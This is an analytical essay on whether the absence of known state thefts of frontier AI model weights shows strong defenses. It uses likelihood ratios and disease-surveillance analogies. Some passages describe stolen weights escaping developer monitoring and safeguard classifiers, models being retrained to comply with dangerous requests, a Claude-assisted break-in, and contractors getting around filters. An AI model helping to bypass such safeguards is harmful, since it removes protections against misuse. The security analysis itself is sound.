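# Does the absence of any publicly known theft of frontier AI model weights show that developers can resist states?

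## The public record and the conclusions people draw from it

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the best capability of the day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. What each of them most needs to guard is a set of files holding its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone with a copy of those files and enough computers can run the model. Security researchers have warned for years that foreign governments will come after them. Yet as of early December 2026, no theft by a state of a closed frontier model's weights has come to light. ("Closed" means that the developer keeps the weights to itself and lets customers reach the model only over the internet.)

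A company can go years without a theft even if its defenses are weak, just as a house with a bad lock can go years without a burglary. The absence of any publicly known theft of frontier model weights (the "clean record") may be reassuring, but it doesn't by itself show that developers have resistance, meaning defenses that would probably defeat a determined state operation. A determined state operation is a well-funded attempt by a capable state that makes these weights a priority target.

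### Why a copy is worth stealing

A language model turns text into numbers and runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The model's architecture fixes the order of these steps, and the weights are the numbers the model multiplies by. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the output becomes useful. Nearly everything the trained model can do is stored in the weight files, and a copy of those files works exactly as well as the original.

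Stealing a model's weights would spare a thief the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of running the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding the cost of data and of the research behind the training methods. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief with a stolen copy of GPT-4 could therefore spend $78 million to generate more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. These figures are for 2023 models, and training costs were already rising fast. The thief would also need the model's architecture, but that is a small amount of information,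 many employees have to know it, and an expert might be able to infer it from the weights.

Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, also explained in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that a developer cannot supervise a stolen copy. It can monitor how its customers use a model and cut them off, but it cannot monitor a copy running on somebody else's machines. Whoever holds the weights can also train the model to comply with dangerous requests that the developer trained it to refuse.

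Better models appear quickly, and Nevo said that whether this makes stolen weights less valuable depends on the thief's purpose. In economic competition between countries, a newer model does make an old one less valuable, though the theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. For someone who wants to do one terrible thing with a model, it hardly matters that a better one exists a few months later.

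Selling the stolen model is a much less promising plan. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* points out that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to compete with OpenAI on price, so it would make little money by offering the model to the public. The best target may be a model the public has never used. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the theft of models developers are still testing and using internally is the greater danger.

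### The five security levels

The scale that people in the field now use to grade the protection of weights also comes from RAND's study. It runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker that a developer's defenses would probably stop.

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort and take what is easy.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, that is, employees or others with legitimate access.
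- SL4: the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies.
- SL5: the operations those same agencies care about most.

The relevant step here is from SL3 to SL4. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that a developer at SL3 can keep out criminal groups but can't reliably keep out skilled government hackers. Only SL5 addresses a determined state operation. In the talk *Security*, a speaker for the AI safety group FAR.AI said that nobody publishes where the companies stand and guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4.

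A security level is a prediction that a developer's defenses would probably hold against a particular kind of attacker. The public record covers only past events, and incompletely, so a developer at SL3 and one at SL5 could both have no publicly known thefts.

### What the clean record covers

The claim is only that no state is publicly known to have stolen weights from a frontier developer that keeps them closed. It appears to hold as of 5 December 2026. That week's press coverage is a fair test, since a reporter writing about how exposed the leading developers are would mention a known theft. Faisal, summarising a *Financial Times* investigation, describes what could follow if somebody stole the models but mentions no actual theft.

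In April, the website Aesop Academy (2026) wrote that US officials had cited weights turning up on private Chinese servers after short periods of public exposure, but it named no model and no confirmed victim. The White House did issue a memorandum about Chinese companies that month, but *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes it as a warning about distillation, which is different from stealing weights and is discussed below. Weights that a company has briefly exposed to everyone are also a poor test of whether a state can break in. The website's claim is too poorly supported to count as a known theft, but it is a reason to say "no theft has come to light" rather than "no theft has happened".

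Several well-known incidents fall outside the claim, including two that involved weights. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, making the weights available to anyone. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model and blamed the leak on an employee of a customer with early access. RAND was referring to these episodes when it counted at least one case, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irretrievably.

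No state is known to have taken part in either leak. Both models got out through people whom the developer or its customer had trusted with a copy, so no one had to break in. Nevo illustrates how quickly this risk grows as more people get access. If 50 employees can read the weights and you are 98% confident that each will stay honest, the chance that all 50 do is 0.98^50, or about 36%, assuming their choices are independent. The 98% is illustrative, so the result doesn't estimate how often weights leak, but it does explain why RAND treats insiders as a serious class of attacker.

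People learned of the LLaMA and Miqu leaks within days because the leakers put the files on public websites. A state's spy would not publish stolen weights, so these two cases are a poor guide to how quickly a state's theft would become known.

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, comes closer to state espionage but did not involve weights. According to US prosecutors, he began in May 2022 to copy text from internal files into a note-taking application on his company laptop, convert the notes to PDFs and upload them to a personal account, while he was building ties with technology companies in China. The files described the chips and software with which Google runs its AI data centers. Prosecutors announced the first charges in March 2024, and in January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Under US law, economic espionage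 requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it. The conviction therefore contradicts the claim that nobody has stolen AI secrets for China's benefit, but leaves open the claim that no state has stolen weights.

Distillation causes more confusion than any of these, because politicians and companies often call it theft. It means asking a strong model a great many questions and training another model on its outputs. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts (cited in Sokhansanj). *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US security agencies warned about the same practice in September. Sokhansanj objects to the word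 "theft" partly on legal grounds and partly because the distiller only receives the model's answers and never gets inside the developer's systems. The weights are not taken, so even a large distillation campaign is no evidence of how well the developer guards them.

In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They were not working for a state. Their effort was part of a bug-hunting program, as Rao (2026) noted in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. The break-in does not change the fact that no theft of frontier model weights is publicly known, but it makes that fact harder to read as a sign that these companies are difficult to break into.

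### Reassurance and alarm from the same silence

The Washington Times (2024) reported an example of someone relying on the absence of known thefts. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, had been talking to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers for an inquiry into their security, in coordination with the State Department. One insider said that a security official at one of the labs had told an AI worker that the lab was not worried about Chinese theft of its work, because no model resembling it had emerged in China. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, paraphrased the reasoning: no Chinese system had matched the lab's quality on public leaderboards, "so therefore they must not have stolen."

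This is hearsay, passed through several people, about a lab that Gladstone would not name, so it is weak evidence of what developers in general believe. The argument itself holds only if a thief would run the stolen model, let the public see it, and leave it recognisable. Gladstone's researchers doubted the second condition, because they could not see why a lab would expect spies to show off what they had stolen.

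More careful writers have used similar reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with a model close to the best American ones, and some people wondered whether it had help. In the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), researchers wrote that they had no way to determine whether anyone had stolen weights, but that the lack of "secondary indicators" made theft unlikely. They did not list those indicators. They added that weight files are massive and that probably only the victim would notice a theft.

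That last remark is hard to reconcile with the judgment before it. If only the victim is likely to notice a theft, outsiders learn little from noticing nothing. This also makes the lab official's reasoning in Gladstone's story seem odd. The official worked for the potential victim and could presumably ask for the records of who had copied what, yet gave a reason for not worrying that anyone could have checked online. Perhaps the official had better reasons and did not share them with a colleague, but the newspaper's version of the story includes none.

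Others believe the thefts have already happened. Edouard Harris, Gladstone's technology chief, told the same newspaper that what American labs develop "is just being stolen on a routine basis." The evidence his firm described was that staff took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work, and that some ran experiments on laptops without proper supervision. Working in cafés is common in the technology industry, as the newspaper noted, but it is a reasonable concern when the work is sensitive. These habits show that a theft might be easy, but not that one took place, let alone that thefts are routine. Harris also spoke only of "the stuff" that the labs develop, which could as easily mean research ideas or code as weights.

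In March 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen compared the security of American AI labs to Swiss cheese and suggested that secrets could easily pass to Beijing, according to *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024). He wrote that he assumed China had already penetrated the labs and was copying their research and code every night, but he offered no incident to support this. Elon Musk joined in to say that a state would find it easy to steal OpenAI's intellectual property. Andreessen made his remarks during a public quarrel with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, in which he attacked the company's decision to keep its work closed. He also demanded that the government nationalise OpenAI, though he later made clear that he did not want this to happen. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time.

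The reassured side pointed out that no stolen models had appeared, and the alarmed side pointed to weak security. Neither identified a theft or a serious attempt that had failed, and only a failed attempt would be direct evidence that developers can resist states. Gladstone's founders were right that the lack of a Chinese copy does not show that a lab is safe, but weak security does not establish that theft is "routine" either. How often states try to steal models, and what they do with what they take, are separate questions from how hard it would be.

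### Three explanations of a clean record

One possible explanation for the lack of publicly known thefts is that capable states have made determined attempts to steal the weights and developers' defenses have stopped them. The conclusion that developers can resist states depends on this explanation, and if it is true, developers deserve credit for the clean record. We would expect the failed attempts to leave some trace, at least inside the companies, such as intruders expelled, recruiters reported, or an employee dismissed for copying files. The public might hear of only a few of these incidents.

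It is also possible that no one has seriously tested the defenses. States may have probed the companies, as they probe almost everyone, without making the weights a priority. They might have judged the models not yet worth a major operation, or found that distillation gave them enough of what they wanted. The absence of known thefts would then result from the attackers' choices and would not show how good the defenses are. A theft could follow as soon as a government changed its mind.

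The remaining possibility is that a state has the weights of one or more models and the public does not know. The public record would look the same as it does now if the developer missed the intrusion, or if it found out and told only the government or nobody. It would also look the same if an intelligence service learned of the theft from its own sources and kept quiet to protect them.

The explanations can all be true, since the absence of known thefts covers several developers, a few years and more than one capable state. One company may have stopped a real attempt, another may have lost a model without noticing, and a third may not have been worth targeting yet.

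## When silence counts as evidence

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false as a general rule, though it is the usual warning to anyone who finds a clean record reassuring. Donald Rumsfeld, the former US Defense Secretary, used it to answer critics of the Iraq war, arguing that the lack of evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was not evidence that it had none. In *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (2013), the philosophers Pedersen and Kallestrup write that they are inclined to think he had no warrant for this.

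Econlib, an economics website, quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the proof. Before someone looks for a sign of something, their confidence in it is a weighted average of the confidence they would have after finding the sign and the confidence they would have after failing to find it. An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so if finding the sign would raise their confidence, failing to find it must lower it.

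The absence of any publicly known theft may not much lower the chance that one has happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a distant house is on fire, and that only a fire would produce smoke. If smoke from a fire would be visible 20% of the time, seeing none lowers the chance of a fire to about 8%. If it would be visible 95% of the time, seeing none lowers the chance to about 0.5%.

The same reasoning applies to stolen weights. If news of a theft would be evidence against a developer's defenses, the lack of such news is evidence in their favor. So the lab official who was reassured by the lack of a Chinese copy was making a legitimate kind of argument, though perhaps a weak one.

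### The likelihood ratio

It helps to start with an unrealistically simple case. Suppose a state is certain to attack, weak defenses always fail and resistant defenses always hold. Let k stand for visibility, the probability that a theft which happened would be publicly known by now. If the developer's defenses are resistant, there was no theft, and the record is clean with probability 1. If they are weak, there was a theft, and the record is clean only if the theft stayed hidden, which has probability 1 − k. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the clean record is if defenses resist states than if they do not:

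likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − k)

The ratio is 1.11 if only one theft in ten would be known by now (k = 0.1) and 10 if nine in ten would be (k = 0.9). Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the updated odds. Someone who thought resistance and weakness equally likely would therefore move from 50% confidence in resistance to about 53% in the first case and about 91% in the second. If thefts never came to light, the ratio would be 1 and the clean record would not be evidence either way.

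Logic textbooks often treat reasoning from a lack of evidence as a fallacy, the "argument from ignorance". Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, trace that view to John Locke. The stock example is that ghosts must exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Yet most people would accept an argument of the same form, "this drug is safe, because large trials found no side effects". Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, attribute the problem to the examples' content rather than their form. A large trial would probably have found a common side effect, but we would expect nobody to have disproved ghosts whether or not they exist, so the failure to disprove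 them has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

If a town is missing from a train's timetable, the train doesn't stop there, because the timetable lists every stop. This is about as strong as evidence from silence gets. No such list exists for stolen AI models, so the absence of any publicly known theft is weaker evidence that none has occurred.

Most everyday cases fall somewhere in between, and the philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied them in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). According to Pedersen and Kallestrup, he thinks a belief based on this reasoning is reliable if there is a source that would pass on the news, covers the subject reliably, has had enough time to find out and report, and has stayed silent. A report must also have been likely to reach the person drawing the conclusion.

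Goldberg gives a good and a bad example of inferring something from silence in a newspaper column, *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*. A fan who worries that a team will trade its star player can reasonably take the absence of news to mean that the trade hasn't happened yet. A friend of Goldberg's used the same reasoning to deny that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, saying he would have heard if it had. It had fallen, but the news media had given it little attention.

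The theft of model weights differs from both cases. Reporters would be eager to cover it, unlike falling poverty, but they might never find out. Pedersen and Kallestrup also cite the philosopher Axel Gelfert's point that evidence has to travel beyond whoever first comes across it, often through a chain of sources. A national news agency, for example, may depend on a global one, which depends on its reporters in the field. If the first person to learn of a theft is a security engineer whose employer wants it kept quiet, reporters' eagerness to cover it makes little difference.

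Historians face the same difficulty with old texts. Marco Polo's account of China does not mention the Great Wall, and some readers have taken this as evidence that he never went there. That conclusion depends on how likely a real visitor was to see the wall and write about it, which is much harder to establish than the omission.

### The ceiling

The simple case unrealistically assumed that an attack was certain and that the defenses alone decided its outcome. Let a be the probability that a capable state mounted a determined operation during the period. Let s_R and s_W be the probabilities that such an operation succeeds against resistant and weak defenses, respectively. Defenses count as resistant if they would probably defeat such an operation, so s_R is below one half, but it need not be zero.

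The public learns of a theft only if a state tries, succeeds and is found out. With resistant defenses, the probability of all three is a·s_R·k, so the probability of a clean record is 1 − a·s_R·k. With weak defenses it is 1 − a·s_W·k. The likelihood ratio becomes:

likelihood ratio = (1 − a·s_R·k) / (1 − a·s_W·k)

Setting a = 1, s_R = 0 and s_W = 1 gives back the simple case.

This ratio can never exceed 1 / (1 − a·s_W), however visible thefts are. The numerator is at most 1, and the denominator is smallest when k = 1, where it equals 1 − a·s_W. If there was an even chance of a determined operation, the ratio could not exceed 2, even if weak defenses failed every time and every theft became public.

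Even if every theft became public, the absence of reports would show only that no theft had happened. A weakly defended developer can escape theft because nobody tried, or because the one serious attempt went wrong, and news coverage can't rule out either possibility.

Suppose, for illustration, that an operation succeeds 10% of the time against resistant defenses and 80% against weak ones.

| Probability of a determined operation (a) | Ratio if k = 0.1 | Ratio if k = 0.5 | Ratio if k = 1 | Ceiling |
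|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.22 | 1.58 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 3.25 | 3.57 |

The ceiling is slightly higher than the ratio at k = 1 because it doesn't account for resistant defenses occasionally failing. The clean record provides almost no evidence that developers can resist states if only one theft in ten comes to light (the left-hand column), even if a determined operation was nearly certain. The same is true if an operation was unlikely (the top row), even if every theft comes to light.

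A publicly known theft would be far stronger evidence than its absence. Its probability is a·s_W·k with weak defenses and a·s_R·k with resistant ones. The ratio of the two is s_W / s_R, because a and k cancel, and it equals 8 with the numbers above. One known theft would therefore multiply the odds of weak defenses by eight, whatever we believed about attempts and visibility. The absence of known thefts moves the odds the other way, often by a factor barely above 1.

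In *Absence of evidence and evidence of absence*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) uses likelihood ratios to assess how fossils of intermediate forms bear on whether two species have a common ancestor, where the evidence is similarly lopsided. Finding such a fossil can be strong evidence that they do. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that they don't, since few animals leave fossils and people have dug up only a small share of those that exist. Sober also illustrates how the method of looking affects what turns up, with the example of a net whose holes are too wide to catch any small fish from a lake full of them.

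The formula simplifies by using the same a for both kinds of developer. A state that can tell which developers are weak may prefer to attack them. The a in the denominator should then be larger than the a in the numerator, which makes the clean record better evidence of resistance than the table suggests. The ceiling still applies, but it is calculated with the larger a.

### What visibility consists of

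A theft can become public in two ways. The victim may notice it, with probability d, and the news may then get out, with probability p, through an announcement, a legal filing or an employee who talks. Or the theft may come to light without the victim's help, with probability u. A defector might describe it, another government might expose it, or a rival's model might turn out to be a copy.

The theft stays hidden only if both routes fail. The first fails with probability 1 − d·p and the second with probability 1 − u. If they fail independently, we can multiply these and subtract the result from 1:

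k = 1 − (1 − d·p)(1 − u)

For example, if victims notice half of all thefts, 40% of those become public, and other routes expose 10% of thefts, then k, the chance that a theft becomes publicly known, is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If victims noticed every theft, k would rise only to 0.46, because most of those thefts would still stay private. All of these probabilities depend on how long ago the theft took place, since a theft from last month has had little time to become public.

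The assumption that the routes are independent is doubtful, because a very careful thief is harder for the victim to notice and also harder for everyone else to expose. If, in the example, the victim's side would have made public every theft that other routes exposed, visibility would be only 0.2. When the routes tend to succeed and fail together, treating them as independent makes thefts look more visible than they are.

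### How to show that a disease is absent

Veterinary epidemiologists have worked for years on a closely related problem. A country may need to show that its animals are free of a disease, for instance to justify strict import rules, but it cannot test every animal. Officials used to rely on either statistical analysis of representative surveys or unquantified judgments about messier evidence. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) offered a way to analyze the messier evidence quantitatively too. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes this as the current reference method for complex surveillance systems.

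Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, assessed whether Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of a fox tapeworm that can cause a deadly disease in people. Nobody had ever detected it there. They first assumed how common the parasite would be if it were present (the "design prevalence"), which they set at 1% for foxes. Then they estimated the chance of each step between an infected animal and a confirmed case. With an infected pig, a meat inspector has to notice the liver damage (about 10%) and send in a sample (about 20%), and the laboratory has to identify the parasite (about 40%). Multiplying these gives a less than 1% chance that meat inspection leads to a confirmed case.

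They then calculated, for each species, the chance that a year's testing would find at least one infected animal. To get the sensitivity of the whole system, Se, they multiplied the chances of missing the parasite in each species and subtracted the product from 1, as the formula for k does with its two routes. If P is the probability of infection before the year's results, the probability of freedom from infection after a year with no detections is (1 − P) / (1 − P·Se). Such a year multiplies the odds of freedom by 1 / (1 − Se), the ratio from the simple case with Se in place of k.

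By the end of 2009, the estimated probability of freedom from the parasite was 99% for Sweden and 98% for the other two countries. Foxes contributed most to Sweden's estimate, although laboratories there examined only a few hundred a year. Inspectors also examined more than 207,000 Swedish wild boar over the decade, but that work never had more than about a 3% chance of revealing the parasite in any one year. Having many observers helps little if each has almost no chance of recognising what they see. For the same reason, the amount of journalism about AI companies is a poor measure of how visible a theft would be.

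The method also assumes that there are no false alarms, because veterinarians follow up every suspicious result until they are sure. News outlets sometimes publish false reports. In December 2012, for example, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* prematurely published an obituary of George H. W. Bush online. The equivalent precaution in judging whether the record is clean is to count only well-supported reports of theft.

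Epidemiologists want to know whether the disease is present, and they don't have to show that the animals are immune to it. A herd can be free of a disease simply because no infected animal ever came near. The corresponding finding for an AI developer would be that nobody has stolen its weights. Showing that the developer can resist states requires the extra terms a, s_R and s_W, which create the ceiling.

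In epidemiology, even a long period without detected cases can't establish for certain that a disease is absent, because it can always be reintroduced. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, a study of polio monitoring in Australia, calculates that confidence in freedom from infection never rises above about 91% if there is a 1% chance of a new introduction in each period and surveillance has a 10% chance of catching an infection. Developers similarly keep giving states new targets by training new models, so years without a known theft of older weights are weaker evidence about the security of the latest ones.

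### A silence that misled

Nigeria went 23 months, from August 2014 to June 2016, without detecting wild poliovirus. In July 2016 the virus was detected again in the northeastern state of Borno. Genetic analysis linked it weakly to a virus last seen in the region in 2013, which suggested that it had been spreading there unnoticed.

In *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) applied the Martin method retrospectively and estimated that Nigeria's surveillance had only a 5–9% chance each month of catching an infection at the low level they were testing for. Even at 7% a month, 23 months without a detection multiply the odds that the country was free of infection by about 5.3, raising even odds to 84%. The full model gave 85%. For August 2020, when officials certified that Nigeria had eliminated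 the virus, it gave 98%.

Nightingale and colleagues count both results as support for the method. That seems fair but generous. An estimate of 85% leaves a 15% chance of being wrong, so the virus's return doesn't refute it, but two episodes in one country can't show that the percentages are accurate. An earlier model they describe did worse. Using data up to March 2015, it gave a better than 99% chance of detecting a case by the end of 2015 if the virus was still circulating. The virus was still circulating, but no case turned up until July 2016.

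Conflict had made parts of Borno inaccessible, which probably disrupted both vaccination and surveillance. The virus survived where people were least able to look for it, while routine surveillance measures stayed above target in most of the country. AI companies probably have a similar problem. A developer with weak defenses may also keep poor logs and have few people reading them, so the thefts most likely to succeed would be the least likely to be noticed.

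If thefts from weakly defended developers are less likely to become known, then using the same k (the chance that a theft becomes known) for every developer overstates how much a clean record shows about the weak ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a determined operation. Against resistant defenses it succeeds 30% of the time, and 80% of those thefts become known. Against weak defenses it succeeds 80% of the time, but only 20% of those thefts become known. The probability of a clean record is then 0.88 with resistant defenses and 0.92 with weak ones. The likelihood ratio is about 0.96, so the clean record is very slight evidence against resistance. I don't expect the gap in visibility to be this wide in practice, but even a smaller gap makes a clean record weaker evidence of resistance.

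### Guesses and bounds

The values of a, s_R, s_W and k are guesses, because nobody has a list of past state operations against frontier developers from which to calculate them. Using them in a formula can make them look like measurements.

Epidemiologists have a milder version of the same problem. Wahlström and colleagues relied on expert opinion where they had no data, so they checked how much their guesses affected the results. Cutting the initial probability of infection from 50% to 20% made no difference to the results for 2009, because ten years of effective surveillance had outweighed it. But lowering the assumed prevalence in foxes from 1% to 0.05% cut Sweden's probability of freedom from infection from 99% to 54%, and Norway's from 98% to 35%. Finland stayed at 98% because experienced biologists there had also been dissecting thousands of voles and other small rodents, so the result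 did not depend on foxes alone.

Both findings apply to model theft. When surveillance is poor, the conclusion depends more on the starting assumption, as it did in Nigeria, so people who begin with opposite views of the labs' security will end with opposite views. The assumed prevalence corresponds to how conspicuous we imagine a theft to be. A state that sells access to a stolen model is easier to catch than one that keeps a single copy on an isolated network, so an estimate of visibility based on the first would be far too high for the second.

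A precise figure for the likelihood ratio would be hard to defend. An upper limit can be easier to defend, because the ratio is large only if a, s_W and k are all large. For the clean record to double the odds that developers can resist states, the product of the three must be at least 0.5, which requires about 0.79 for each if they are equal. For it to multiply the odds by ten, the product must be at least 0.9, or about 0.97 for each.

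A modest limit on one factor can therefore keep silence from being strong evidence. Suppose that no more than a fifth of the thefts victims notice become public, and that other routes expose no more than a tenth of all thefts. Then k is at most 0.28, even if victims notice every theft. On the most generous assumptions about everything else, that an attack was certain, that weak defenses always fail and that resistant ones never do, the ratio is at most 1.39, which would raise someone's confidence from 50% to 58%. If the two routes never exposed the same theft, k could reach 0.3 and the ratio 1.43, so the assumption of independence hardly matters here.

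The limits in this example are invented, and real ones would need evidence. If a, s_W and k could each be anything from 0 to 1, the ratio could be anything from 1 upwards and we would learn nothing from the formula. But a good upper limit on visibility is enough to show that the clean record is weak evidence, even if we have no idea how often states have tried. Showing that it is strong evidence would require good lower limits on all three inputs.

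## Whether a state has tried, and why it would hide success

How much the absence of publicly known thefts shows depends partly on a, the chance that a capable state has made a determined attempt to steal a frontier developer's weights. That chance depends on what a government could gain from a copy that it couldn't get more easily elsewhere. A government that succeeded would have to decide whether to let anyone find out, and its decision would affect visibility, k.

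### What a copy would give a state

Running a stolen copy would free a state from the developer's monitoring, which can cut an operation short. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of hackers, apparently working for the Russian state, who used Claude to automate much of their spying on Ukrainian and European governments. Claude helped them write phishing emails, run their malware and sort what they stole. Anthropic disrupted the operation and identified more than 20 organisations the group had targeted.

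A thief could retrain the model to comply with dangerous requests, and would also escape the developer's classifiers, which are programs separate from the weights that block dangerous requests and answers. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic offered its strongest hacking model, Mythos 5, by invitation only, and sold Fable 5 to the public. The two have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of a company document. Fable 5 only has more classifiers, so anyone who stole its weights would have Mythos 5.

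Some models are available only inside the company that built them. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) that it trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, including one it calls Model 2. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad. A state can't subscribe to such a model or distil it from outside, so theft is the obvious way to get it. Banerjee sees the most value in stealing an internal model that speeds up AI research. If OpenAI had a future "GPT-8" that made its researchers five times as productive, a country that stole it could give its own researchers the same help.

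A rival's engineers could learn a model's architecture from its weights, as Banerjee notes, but little about how the developer trained it (though an intruder who can reach the weights has probably taken research secrets as well). Running the model would be more useful than studying its weights. The Cipher Brief points out that Chinese developers could train smaller, cheaper models on a stolen model's outputs. They could ask it as many questions as their computers allowed and read its reasoning in full, whereas Anthropic shows customers only a summary.

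### Cheaper routes

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes three ways China tries to make up for its shortage of computing power. China looks for more chips, it spies on foreign industry, and its companies distil American models.

Distillation already happens on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. An outside researcher cited by CNAS estimated that these exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. By comparison, one stage of training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, needed only about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic was attributing 151 million exchanges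 to a single Alibaba operation. Distillers risk little, because they open another account when a developer closes one.

Nobody has to steal open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights. The Cipher Brief reports that the Chinese military already uses American open-weight models. According to CNAS, a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system built on DeepSeek's technology. Banerjee argues that stolen weights add little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the best closed ones.

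A state's agents can also pay for access, through resellers if the developer doesn't serve their country. People can sometimes use even restricted models without having the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's systems that let them use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models at the time, for about two weeks.

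A stolen model also needs computers to run on. Distillers use the American developer's machines to produce their data, but a thief has to supply its own, and CNAS describes China's deficit in computing power as large and growing. That deficit is a serious obstacle to serving millions of customers, but it matters much less to an intelligence service with a few hundred users or a developer who wants training data. At the rate RAND gave for GPT-4, less than half a cent per thousand tokens, generating 400 billion tokens would cost under $2 million. Today's models cost different amounts to run, but the total would have to be many times larger to deter a government.

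The substitutes therefore weaken the commercial motive for theft more than the military one. A company that wants a competitive chatbot can get much of what it needs by distillation. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes an April memorandum in which the White House acknowledged that distilled models fall short of the full capabilities of the originals, but customers may accept a slightly weaker model at a lower price. A military hacking unit that wants the strongest model available, without classifiers or monitoring, has no equally good alternative to the weights.

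### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the US government's most detailed public account of the practice. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

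The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. This error doesn't undermine the main charge, which the developers' own reports support.

The agencies' summary of the campaigns does not mention weights. The three immediate actions they recommend to American companies are to detect suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another. None of these would stop an intruder from copying the weight files.

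The omission is weak evidence that no weights were stolen, because the advisory is a public document about distillation and agencies that knew of a theft might well keep it out. Judging by the charges, the six companies probably lacked the weights of the models they were distilling, since a company with its own copy of Claude wouldn't need thousands of fraudulent accounts to question it. A Chinese intelligence service could still have had a copy and not shared it with them.

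### As distillation gets harder

Developers are now trying to close routes that are easier than stealing weights, and this may make theft more attractive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes this argument about the company's own defenses. As ai.rud.is summarises it, stricter customer checks, limits on accounts whose data the company doesn't keep, and defenses against distillation all make it harder to use a model without safeguards. The company also expects its defenses to become harder to maintain as it rents computers from more providers and as attackers get better models of their own.

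Anthropic offers this argument about incentives without evidence that any state has changed its plans. Still, the argument is plausible, and distillation, the cheaper route, does seem to be getting harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. But distillers have adapted before. CNAS notes that when Anthropic released a new model during one of MiniMax's campaigns, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

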